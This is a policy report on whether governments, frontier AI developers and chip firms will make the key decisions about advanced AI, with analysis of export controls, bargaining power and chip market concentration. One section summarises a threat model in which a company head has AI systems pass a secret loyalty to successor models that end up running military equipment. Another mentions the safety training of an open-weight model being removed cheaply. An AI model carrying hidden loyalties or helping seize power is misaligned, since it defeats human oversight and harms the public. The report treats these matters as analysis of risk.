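# Who is likely to make the most consequential decisions about advanced AI: governments, frontier developers and chip firms

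## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Equipment makers build the machines that print chips, chipmakers produce the processors, cloud companies install them in data centers, and AI companies use the data centers to train advanced models and answer users' requests. Governments fund some of this work and restrict other parts of it. Many people who work on AI policy expect a small set of actors to determine how the technology turns out: national security policymakers in a few governments, the AI companies with the most computing power, and the firms that make the chips.

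### Versions of the claim

People who hold this view differ over which group they rank first. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from a career advice organisation, expects the US federal government to be the world's most consequential regulator of AI, because it has jurisdiction over the most prominent developers (the guide names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and over key parts of the chip supply chain. A companion guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, suggests that the US government may be the single most important actor of any kind. This is a much stronger claim, because the world's most important regulator could still matter less than the companies it regulates.

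The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private firms make many of the most consequential choices about frontier AI: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. He also recognises that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds far more concentration among the suppliers of chipmaking equipment, packaging and refined minerals than among the developers of models. In his view, whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply also controls the output that requires it.

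Developers and their critics also hold versions of the view. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* treats computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models, and attributes the democracies' lead in it to inventive companies and US export controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that those controls hold back, so its account is better evidence that developers hold the view than that the view is right. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a critical analysis of the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, traces the push for ever larger general-purpose models to choices by powerful people at a few companies. People who would agree on little else share this view, but many of them read one another, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

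Governments, frontier developers and chip firms are three of many groups that could make the most consequential decisions about advanced AI. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, defines "key actors" as those whose decisions significantly shape the outcomes of advanced AI, either directly or by strongly affecting what other actors decide. It lists candidates including standards bodies, courts, UN agencies, employees, journalists and the film industry, and says their relative importance varies hugely with one's worldview. Leung's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, which presents a model drawn from earlier technologies, treats researchers as a third force alongside states and firms.

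So the claim must be stated in a way that evidence could count against. A workable version is that the three groups will make most of the decisions that matter most for transformative AI, and that they will have a real choice when they make them. It fails if others make those decisions, or if the three groups could hardly have acted differently.

### Transformative AI, frontier developers, compute and national security policymakers

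*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser's 2020 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had. That is a far higher bar than people usually have in mind when they speak of a "fourth industrial revolution", but it does not require artificial general intelligence, or any particular design or set of abilities. In Muehlhauser's deliberately extreme example, a few narrow systems could meet the definition if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and control and an unintended nuclear war followed. In that case two governments would have made the consequential decision, and the AI company with the most computing power might have had no part in it.

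A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies that qualify change over time. *Advanced AI Governance*, compiled while UN members were negotiating the digital compact they adopted in 2024, lists Adept, Inflection and Aleph Alpha among the leading firms pursuing general AI, and few people would list the same firms today. A claim about "the frontier developers" therefore refers to whichever companies are at the frontier when the decision is made.

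Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, all of which require skilled people. Compute, unlike the other two, is physical. Two users cannot use the same processor capacity at the same moment, and whoever possesses a chip can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms are much harder to contain once published. Most of this compute comes from accelerators, chips designed for the calculations AI models need.

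National security policymakers are heads of government and the defence, intelligence, foreign-policy and export-control officials who act on security grounds, whichever department they work in. In the United States, they include officials in the Department of Defense, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy across agencies. They also include officials in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls on chips, rules that ban sales to listed buyers or countries or require a licence for them. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" much more broadly, for anyone with the authority to change rules or behaviour, including company executives.

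### The supply chain by function

A chip designer draws up an accelerator's circuits and usually hands the design to another company to manufacture. The manufacturer's plant, or fab, builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines that project each layer's pattern onto the wafer with light. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Memory makers supply a separate component, high-bandwidth memory, which holds data close to the processor and delivers it fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

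Data-center operators then install thousands of accelerators, with the networking, cooling and electricity to run them as a single system. Some developers own their data centers, and others rent computing time from cloud companies. To train a model, developers run it on vast amounts of data and gradually adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. They then refine the model with further training, which typically takes less compute. In deployment, many copies of the finished model run at once and respond to users. A single training run takes far more compute than a single response, but Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that responses in total already accounted for most AI compute.

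A firm that supplies another firm's inputs is upstream of it, and the buyer is downstream. The chain extends upstream past the lithography machine to refined minerals such as gallium, and every stage needs electricity. Some stages have only one or two suppliers in the world. These stages are chokepoints, because one supplier, or the government with authority over it, can cut off everyone downstream.

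The effect of a refusal depends on the stage. A fab that cannot buy a new lithography machine still has its old ones, so the loss reaches AI developers slowly. A cloud company can end a customer's access the same day. Control is much weaker after training, because the finished model is a file that thieves can copy or its developer can publish. Withholding new chips will not retrieve the copies.

### What makes a decision consequential

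*Advanced AI Governance* uses "key decision" only for a choice that directly affects how well advanced AI turns out and is hard to reverse. This definition covers scale and reversibility but not what would have happened anyway, which needs separate treatment because it often changes the conclusion about how consequential a decision is.

Scale is how much of the world a decision affects. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States mainly blacklisted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. In October 2022, the Biden administration banned the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. The 2022 rule had greater scale because it applied to every Chinese AI developer, including companies founded later.

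Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible decision. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies. According to 80,000 Hours, a harmful government policy is generally much harder to undo than a bad corporate practice, but exceptions are easy to find. One government rule on model weights proved easier to undo than a company's publication of them would have been. In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of certain advanced models. Chesterman recounts that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

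The counterfactual test compares what happened with what would have happened had the actor chosen otherwise; the larger the difference, the more consequential the decision. Muehlhauser uses the following case to show that technology policy can do a lot of good, but it also shows why the test is needed. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and two American foundations funded a task force on the danger. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced a law that paid for dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the program had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect". But according to Carter's later account, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. So although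 the law mattered enormously, the briefing may have mattered much less, because a similar law was perhaps coming anyway.

Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so any answer to the counterfactual test is an estimate. It has to be based on what rivals or colleagues were about to do, or on what happened in similar cases. The answer also depends on discretion, the range of choices an actor can make without being overruled, replaced or driven out of business. For example, a developer's chief executive would have the authority to halt a project but almost no discretion to keep it halted if the board would appoint a successor within the week to restart it.

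### Ordering, vetoing and narrowing the options

The most visible form of influence is an order. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required US companies to tell the government about any model they were training with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. A company's leaders also give an order when they commission a training run. But formal authority may have little immediate effect. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, four months after the executive order, no publicly known model had reached its general threshold.

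A veto is the ability to stop something by refusing consent or supply. Akimitsu explains why this matters more at a chokepoint than the power to charge high prices. If an input makes up 1 percent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the product's cost by only 1 percent, which most buyers would barely notice. Withdrawing the input stops production altogether if there is no substitute. But a supplier cannot make anyone build something better by refusing to sell. More than one party can also hold a veto over the same sale. A chip firm may agree to a sale that the Bureau of Industry and Security then forbids, so the firm can usually block a sale alone but may not be able to ensure one.

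Narrowing another party's options is harder to see, because that party still appears to choose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that leading AI firms could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain what governments later try to require. A legislature could still vote as it liked, but the companies would already have fixed the practical terms of the question. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a slower version, in which smaller firms, public institutions and governments come to depend on the few companies that control compute, cloud services and models, and find that dependence difficult to escape. Officials can narrow options too. White House offices cannot make law, but 80,000 Hours points out that they steer the agencies that write and enforce the rules.

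### Three questions for every recorded decision

For each decision, we ask who initiated it, who could have stopped it, and what would have happened without it. The first answer identifies whoever gave the order. The second identifies everyone who held a veto, including those who never used it. The third shows what difference the decision made. Narrowing tends to become visible only in the third answer, when we find that the initiator had few alternatives left because someone else had removed the rest.

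The AI Diffusion Rule shows how far the answers can diverge. The Biden administration initiated it, and the next administration had the power to stop it and did. The new administration kept and adapted the existing controls on advanced chips, so the rule could only have changed the outcome through what it added to them. Because it was not enforced, that difference was probably small. The rule belongs on a list of bold government actions, but it would rank well down that list under the counterfactual test.

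The available evidence overrepresents government decisions. Regulations are dated and signed, while a company's decision to skip a safety test or not to train a model may leave no record that outsiders can see. Before the 2023 executive order, the US government typically learned of an advanced new model only after the company had announced it, according to Sastry and colleagues.

### Who will decide and who should

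Predicting that few people will make these decisions is different from arguing that few people should. Writers easily confuse the two, often by using the word "we". Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of it in the book on AI governance he reviews, and objects that showing why "we" need global rules does not explain why the states and companies that hold power would create them.

The forecast does not settle the question of safety either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds that neither concentrated nor widely spread control is automatically safe, because safety depends on whether anyone can hold the decision-makers to account and correct their mistakes. People who accept the same forecast can want opposite things. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* argues that the present course was never inevitable, because a few people chose it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,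 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects rising costs alone to limit frontier training to a very small number of projects, and sets out a US-led partnership that would reduce that number further, from perhaps four to perhaps one.

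## The theoretical arguments for and against a few deciders

Writers who expect a few deciders rarely set out the whole argument. Most defend the part they know best and take the rest for granted. Assembled from their work, it has four premises:

1. The most capable AI needs scarce inputs.
2. Whoever controls a scarce input can deny it to others or set conditions on its use.
3. People at the frontier make the choices that fix long-run outcomes, and they make them early.
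4. Few actors control the inputs, or can coerce those who do.

The argument for a few deciders would fail if advanced AI needed nothing scarce, because nobody would have anything to withhold. It would only weaken if choices at the frontier mattered less than how people later use the technology. The same firms and officials might still decide who trains the best models, but that decision would matter less.

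### Scarce inputs and the frontier

The argument that only a few actors will decide rests almost entirely on compute. Sastry and colleagues single out four of its properties. Outsiders can detect it, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Data centers like the one that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 of that size existed that year. The owner of compute can deny others access to it. Inspectors can measure it, since every chip has a known speed and memory, whereas there is no comparable measure of a researcher's talent. Finally, few firms can produce it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Among compute, data, algorithms and talent, compute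 is the only input that Sastry and colleagues rate high on any of these properties.

They admit that looking only at deep learning, the family of methods behind today's leading models, biases their analysis. Deep learning uses far more compute than some other approaches to AI, and a successful alternative that needed little compute would undo much of the argument.

Even within deep learning, scarcity declines as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance and better chips reduce its price. As an illustration, if the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 10^23 in ten years, a thousandth as much.

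The reply is that the developer with the most compute benefits from the same improvements. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, a few organisations will produce the best ones. Controls on compute can therefore keep someone from having the best model available, but they can only delay someone from getting a model of a given ability.

How much this matters depends on what people want the model for. A country that wants stronger cyber forces than its rival has to stay ahead, but someone who wants help designing a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough. AlphaFold 2 achieved superhuman performance at predicting the shapes of proteins with fewer than 10^23 operations, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The case for expecting a few deciders is therefore stronger for contests over who is ahead than for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability.

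Copying a finished model gets around scarcity more abruptly, and the copy can be altered cheaply. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used one processor to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. But a copied model still needs hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for treating AI as a matter of national security, argues that power will depend both on how capable AI systems are and on how many chips a country has to run them. Someone with a stolen model and one server gets very little of what the original developer gets from a hundred thousand chips, although one server might be enough for a few dangerous uses.

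### Refusal, conditions and competition

Ordinary commerce can produce chokepoints that nobody planned, as the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Businesses tend to join the network that others already use, which makes it more valuable to the next business, until most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, grew from serving about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted faster and safer messages than the telegraph offered, but the network they built also let governments shut a country's banks out of international payments.

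Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. They also describe a panopticon effect, in which a state with authority over a hub collects the information that passes through it. Their detailed cases are bank messaging and the internet, so applying the theory to chips extends it, though they mention supply chains as a likely further case. Chip production certainly has hubs, but they exist more because firms like ASML are hard to replicate than because customers want to be where other customers are.

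In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This definition covers firms as well as states. It is also modest, because an actor with a bargaining advantage may still fail to get what it wants if the other side rejects the terms and goes without.

Setting conditions is harder than refusing outright. A cloud company can demand an audit before it rents out a large cluster, and can end the customer's access if the customer breaks the terms. A chip manufacturer loses that kind of control once it has sold its chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working, or slow down, unless a regulator periodically renewed a digital licence, perhaps through a system run by the chip producer. They also discuss training runs that could start only after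 several parties had signed off, modelled on the locks that require more than one person to release a nuclear weapon. They describe these ideas as speculative, and point out that even if the engineering worked, a rule requiring many signatures to prevent anyone from acting alone would also let any signatory block useful work.

Refusing to supply a target also puts future leverage at risk, because the target starts looking for another supplier. Farrell and Newman report that the initial US decision to cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE off from its suppliers seems to have prompted Beijing to seriously rethink its reliance on foreign chips. They contrast supply networks that have a chokepoint with the oil market, which has too many sellers for anyone to control it from a single point. If each use of a chokepoint encourages others to build around it, the chip market could eventually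 have that many sellers too.

That could take a long time, since extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A ten-year veto would cover the whole decisive period if transformative AI arrived in five years, but very little of that period if it arrived in forty. People often disagree about how important chip controls are because they expect transformative AI at different times.

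A more serious difficulty is that developers who could refuse may lose too much by doing so. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and halts work for a year. If the rival keeps up the same pace, it catches up after three months and then takes the lead. The halt delays the frontier by three months, and the developer ends the year nine months behind. In general, a halt of length *P* by a developer with a lead of length *L* delays the frontier by at most the smaller of *P* and *L*. If the lead is close to zero, so is the delay, however long the halt. The company could lose revenue and staff over a decision that makes little difference under the counterfactual test.

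The same reasoning applies to a chip firm whose customer can buy elsewhere, and to a government that expects a rival state to build whatever it forbids at home. In 2018 Google pulled out of a US defence contract after employees protested. A questioner at a talk that year by the governance researcher Leung pointed out that Microsoft had said it would do such work. Google had a choice, but the Pentagon had other potential suppliers, so Google's refusal may have made little difference to what the Pentagon could buy.

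The objection that competition leaves firms no choice is much stronger against developers than against the sole maker of a lithography machine, because competition cannot constrain a firm that has no competitors. Anyone who makes this objection and also holds that a handful of firms control AI should say which firms each claim is about.

Rivals can also slow down together. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence between states would slow AI development on both sides. Slowing down together is easier when there are few rivals, because each has fewer others to watch.

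Finally, competition constrains only the choices that customers or investors notice. They notice prices, release dates and what a model can do, but are much less likely to notice how thoroughly the developer tested it or whose instructions it would put first in a conflict. A developer's leaders may therefore have considerable influence over what powerful AI is like, though little over when it arrives. Developers' recorded pauses are the most direct test of their influence over timing, but their choices about a model's design may matter more.

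### Early choices or slow adoption

A small group that wants to take control usually needs other people to cooperate. Dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check by making it possible to replace those people with systems loyal to one person.

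They support the claim with an estimate of how large such a workforce could be. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips to perform around 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies, each working around the clock. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a million copies would give a chief executive an enormous staff without the need to persuade anyone to help.

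Early choices matter so much on this account because AI systems would help build their successors. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who has AI workers give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, which each generation passes on until models that share it are running military equipment. A ruler who took power this way could also use AI to preserve the regime's goals indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be useful to states in itself and would also speed up every later military invention.

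Davidson and colleagues describe AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and two of their three main risks also require governments or armies to have deployed it. They expect the danger to come from the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. This list largely matches the deciders in this report but omits chip firms. A chipmaker could slow a project by withholding hardware, but it would not command the AI workforce.

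Leung offers a less dramatic reason to think early choices last. Firms often settle how a technology will work before governments understand it, and governments then adopt the firms' solution. Companies that make DNA to order began voluntarily screening customers' requests for dangerous sequences, and within a couple of years the practice had become US policy. Encryption standards that companies developed early in the market largely became American standards and then spread abroad.

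A large body of work on how technologies change societies challenges these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting them. They expect adoption to take decades, because people and organisations change slowly. Their main example is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

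The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion about competition between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many industries, and to the large number of engineers trained to use them. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier will matter very little, and employers, universities, hospitals, professional bodies and industry regulators will make the consequential decisions.

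Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They expect successful adoption of AI to be a determining factor in national strength. But they also expect adoption to require chips, so even if AI spreads through the whole economy, its users could still depend on a few suppliers, as electricity users depend on power companies.

The main disagreement is over whether AI could do the work needed to adopt it. Electric motors spread slowly because people had to learn new jobs and rebuild factories. The AI workforce that Davidson and colleagues imagine would already know the jobs and could plan the rebuilding. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that real-world tests still take time, that laws still assign liability and that few hospitals would entrust patients to a model just because it was cheap. Past technologies cannot settle the matter, because none could plausibly have replaced the managers who introduced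 it.

Ding's evidence is also limited to explaining which countries became richer and stronger over several decades, but a disaster could happen without decades of adoption. The accidental nuclear war Muehlhauser describes would require only two governments to adopt AI. So the diffusion argument seems strongest for AI's effects on prosperity and ordinary life, and weakest for sudden harms and seizures of power.

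### States, firms and the power to coerce

Even if there are only a few suppliers, they may not be the ones who decide, because a government may be able to order them to sell or to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that security competition will push governments to use whatever power they have. A rival state that builds superintelligence puts everyone in danger if it loses control of it, and may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Either prospect gives a state a reason to interfere, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses by companies or efforts to keep governments out could change this.

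*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten to sabotage rival AI projects, with methods ranging from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centers. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claims that the leading AI powers are already in one. If this is right, the usual lists of deciders leave some out. An intelligence agency in Beijing, for example, would have a kind of veto over a project in California without owning chips or having legal authority there.

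That veto may not be firm. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. *Against racing to AGI* calls it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, although it might slow the most advanced projects for a while. Defending data centers too well could also be dangerous. If developers made them resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state could threaten them only with missiles, which it could hardly use without risking a war.

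In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up. He predicts that the American state will take charge of AI through some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors than to outright nationalisation. It is too early to judge the prediction, since those dates have not yet passed.

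*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States could use the Defense Production Act instead of owning the companies. The Act lets the executive branch make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. Read literally, it might allow the government to direct so much compute to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

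Other writers believe firms have the advantage over governments. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman wrote in 2023 that technology companies hold powers once reserved for nation-states, and described an emerging "technopolar" order. Leung writes that governments may struggle to respond because laws treat technology as fixed while it keeps changing, officials often lack technical knowledge, and the largest companies operate beyond the borders where a government's jurisdiction ends. She does not conclude that companies are sufficient, and notes that they cannot pass laws. A company's position can also disappear quickly. Suleyman was running the AI developer Inflection when he and Bremmer published their essay, but within a year he and most of his staff had left for Microsoft.

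Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, doubt that this contest will have a winner. They expect states and companies to both cooperate and compete, because each needs what the other has. A French government commission admitted in 2024 that in AI, public power "appears largely outmatched". India has declared that it must have sovereign AI, and Nvidia, an American company, promotes its chips as the means for countries to achieve it. When a government buys its sovereign AI from a foreign company, it is hard to say which of them has gained power over the other.

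Treating "the government" as a decider also assumes that it has the institutions to act. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions capable of using it. American companies dominate much of the internet, and US agencies used this to collect vast amounts of information (the panopticon effect), but the United States had no institutions that could order those companies to cut other countries off (the chokepoint effect). The European Union had SWIFT on its own territory but could not use it freely, because it had no equivalent of the US Treasury office that administers sanctions and needed its member states to agree unanimously.

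Governments can acquire such institutions when they feel threatened, as the United States did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Farrell and Newman warn that this is slow and difficult, partly because people at home fear that the state will turn the new powers on them. A divided government does not always add deciders. Sometimes it leaves the decision with one office that nobody else can overrule, and sometimes nobody in government acts and the company does what it had planned.

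### The Shapley-Shubik index: a worked example

Some of these disagreements are about how the number of suppliers affects bargaining power, which a simple calculation can make precise. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index for measuring power in committees. If actors join a coalition one at a time, one of them will eventually make it large enough to win. An actor's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is the one that does so.

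Suppose an AI project can go ahead only with the consent of the government, the only chip firm and any one of three developers. The five actors can join in 120 different orders. A given developer completes the coalition only if the government and the chip firm join first and second, in either order, and the other two developers join last. This happens in 4 of the 120 orders, so each developer has an index of 0.033. The three developers together account for 12 orders. The government and the chip firm have identical roles and share the other 108 equally, which gives each of them an index of 0.45.

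If there is a second chip firm and either one is enough, there are 720 orderings and the government's share rises to 0.583. If there is only one chip firm and one developer, all three actors are indispensable and each has a one-third share.

| Whose consent the project needs | Government | Each chip firm | Each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, the only chip firm, any one of three developers | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.033 |
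| Government, either of two chip firms, any one of three developers | 0.583 | 0.133 | 0.05 |
| Government, the only chip firm, the only developer | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Adding a second chip firm cuts the first firm's index by more than two thirds, and the two firms together have less than the monopolist had. The government gains most of what they lose. By this measure, a policy that encourages competition among chip firms might benefit officials more than the developers who buy the chips. The last row is relevant to plans for a single national project. A developer's index is 0.033 when it has two rivals and ten times that when it has none.

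The index leaves out important features of real politics, including actors' preferences. It gives equal weight to every order in which actors could join, although a government that wants the project is likely to join early and has little reason to use its veto. The index can therefore assign a large share of power to an actor that has no intention of refusing.

Coercion also changes the index values. If the government can order the only chip firm to cooperate, the two effectively become one actor with an index of 0.75, and each of the three developers has 0.083. If it can also order the developers to cooperate, it has all the power. If a court instead rules that the project does not need the government's consent, the government's index falls to zero and the chip firm's rises to 0.75. A ruling on the Defense Production Act could therefore matter more than the arrival of a new chip supplier.

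Dividing the government raises its combined index, even though it makes it harder for the government to get anything done. If two offices must each consent, and there is one chip firm and three developers, each office has an index of 0.317. Together they have 0.633, compared with 0.45 for a united government. The total is higher because the index measures the ability to hold up a project, which either office can do by refusing consent.

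It also takes the project as given. Srivastava and Bullock draw on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who distinguished the power to win a decision from the power to keep a question off the agenda and the power to shape what people want. Veto players are the most visible because they exercise the first kind. A developer with an index of only 0.033 may still have proposed the project, chosen its design and convinced officials that the country needed it.

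### Conditions for being a decider

In theory, a chip firm is a decider if developers cannot manage without its products, no competitor can replace it in time and no government can give it orders. A developer is one if its lead is long enough that its refusal would change what AI the world gets, or if it can make choices that its customers cannot see. Officials need jurisdiction over a supplier or developer, the legal power to use it and colleagues who will not reverse the decision. In every case, the effects of the decision must also last through the years in which everyone else adopts the technology.

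None of the theories can establish that these conditions hold. The number of suppliers at each stage, the length of a developer's lead and whether courts will uphold an order are facts that have to be checked, and some can change within a year.

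## Measured concentration in chips, compute and frontier models

One company makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, one makes nearly all the advanced processors in AI servers, three make high-bandwidth memory, and about five train frontier models. The supply chain therefore becomes less concentrated closer to the finished model. Most public numbers are estimates. Market-research firms estimate suppliers' revenue, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates computing power from company disclosures, financial reports and analysts' figures.

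### Lithography, fabrication and memory

ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, as the technology site Tom's Hardware notes. These machines made up 65 percent of its order backlog in late 2025. They also brought in two thirds of its €6.3 billion in machine sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new lithography machines of all types in 2025, 80 fewer than the year before, yet its total sales rose by 16 percent to €32.7 billion. Entry is hard because a rival would have to match ASML's suppliers as well as ASML, including Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that makes all its optical components.

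TSMC earned 75 percent of contract chipmakers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 65 percent in the second quarter of 2024, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung was second with 6 percent and China's SMIC third with 5 percent. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5 percent for the second quarter, within a point of Counterpoint's figure for the same months. These totals include chips for cars and televisions. For AI servers, TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the advanced logic chips, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

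A newcomer would need a lot of money, since TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 alone. It would also need a good yield, which is the proportion of chips on each wafer that work. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had chips from the newest, 2-nanometre generation on the market in early 2026, months before TSMC's first was due. Yet Counterpoint Research still considered better yields the key to Samsung winning more advanced orders. So three companies can make the newest chips, but a developer that lost access to TSMC could not simply move its orders to the other two.

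Advanced packaging is also a key bottleneck in AI deployment, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Foundry 2.0 Revenue Rises 23% YoY in Q1 2026* (2026). TSMC does much of this work too, but specialists such as ASE and Amkor are taking on more of it because TSMC cannot meet demand.

Three companies supply high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of sales, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). These figures add up to 101 because of rounding. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. Samsung may have taken the lead in the third quarter of 2026. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that quarter's sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스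 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

Each new generation of this memory must pass the accelerator designer's tests, which even experienced suppliers can struggle with. SK Hynix had signal problems with its latest generation, which TrendForce said in June had delayed customers' approval. New factories are also slow to arrive, and 조 writes in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* that the next large memory plants will not open until 2028.

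### The concentration index and the choice of market

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

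For contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, the five companies that Counterpoint names give

75² + 6² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 5,625 + 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 = 5,711.

Smaller firms hold the remaining 7 percent, which adds less than 50 points to the index however it is divided among them. Rounding matters slightly more, because a true TSMC share of 74.5 or 75.5 percent would change the index by about 75 points. The index is around 5,700, and TSMC accounts for almost all of it.

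The definition of the market affects this number much more than any error in the shares does. Some analysts now prefer a broader market called Foundry 2.0, which adds packaging and testing firms, makers of the masks that carry chip patterns, and companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs. Zeng (2026) forecasts in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* that TSMC will have 44 percent of this market in 2026. This looks plausible because TrendForce's figures imply that TSMC earned about $35.9 billion in the first quarter, 42 percent of the $86 billion that Counterpoint gives for the broader market. A 44 percent share contributes 1,936 to the index. Even if just eight other firms made up the rest of the market, with 7 percent each, the total would be only about 2,330.

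| Market | TSMC's share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic chips in AI servers | Over 90% | Over 8,100 |
| Contract chipmaking, third quarter of 2026 | 75% | About 5,700 |
| Foundry 2.0, forecast for 2026 | 44% | 1,936 to about 2,330 |

The narrowest market definition best shows which firms could stop an AI developer from getting chips this year, because it excludes firms that cannot produce an accelerator, such as packaging firms and makers of car chips. Broader definitions are more useful for identifying who might eventually compete with TSMC, since a new entrant would probably come from the firms they include.

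High-bandwidth memory, a specialised form of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers), is also more concentrated than the wider market it belongs to. Its index is about 3,900, down from about 4,760 a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38 percent of all DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29 percent, Micron 21 percent and China's CXMT 9 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Those shares give an index of about 2,800. The wider market includes a Chinese supplier, but the memory that accelerators need comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

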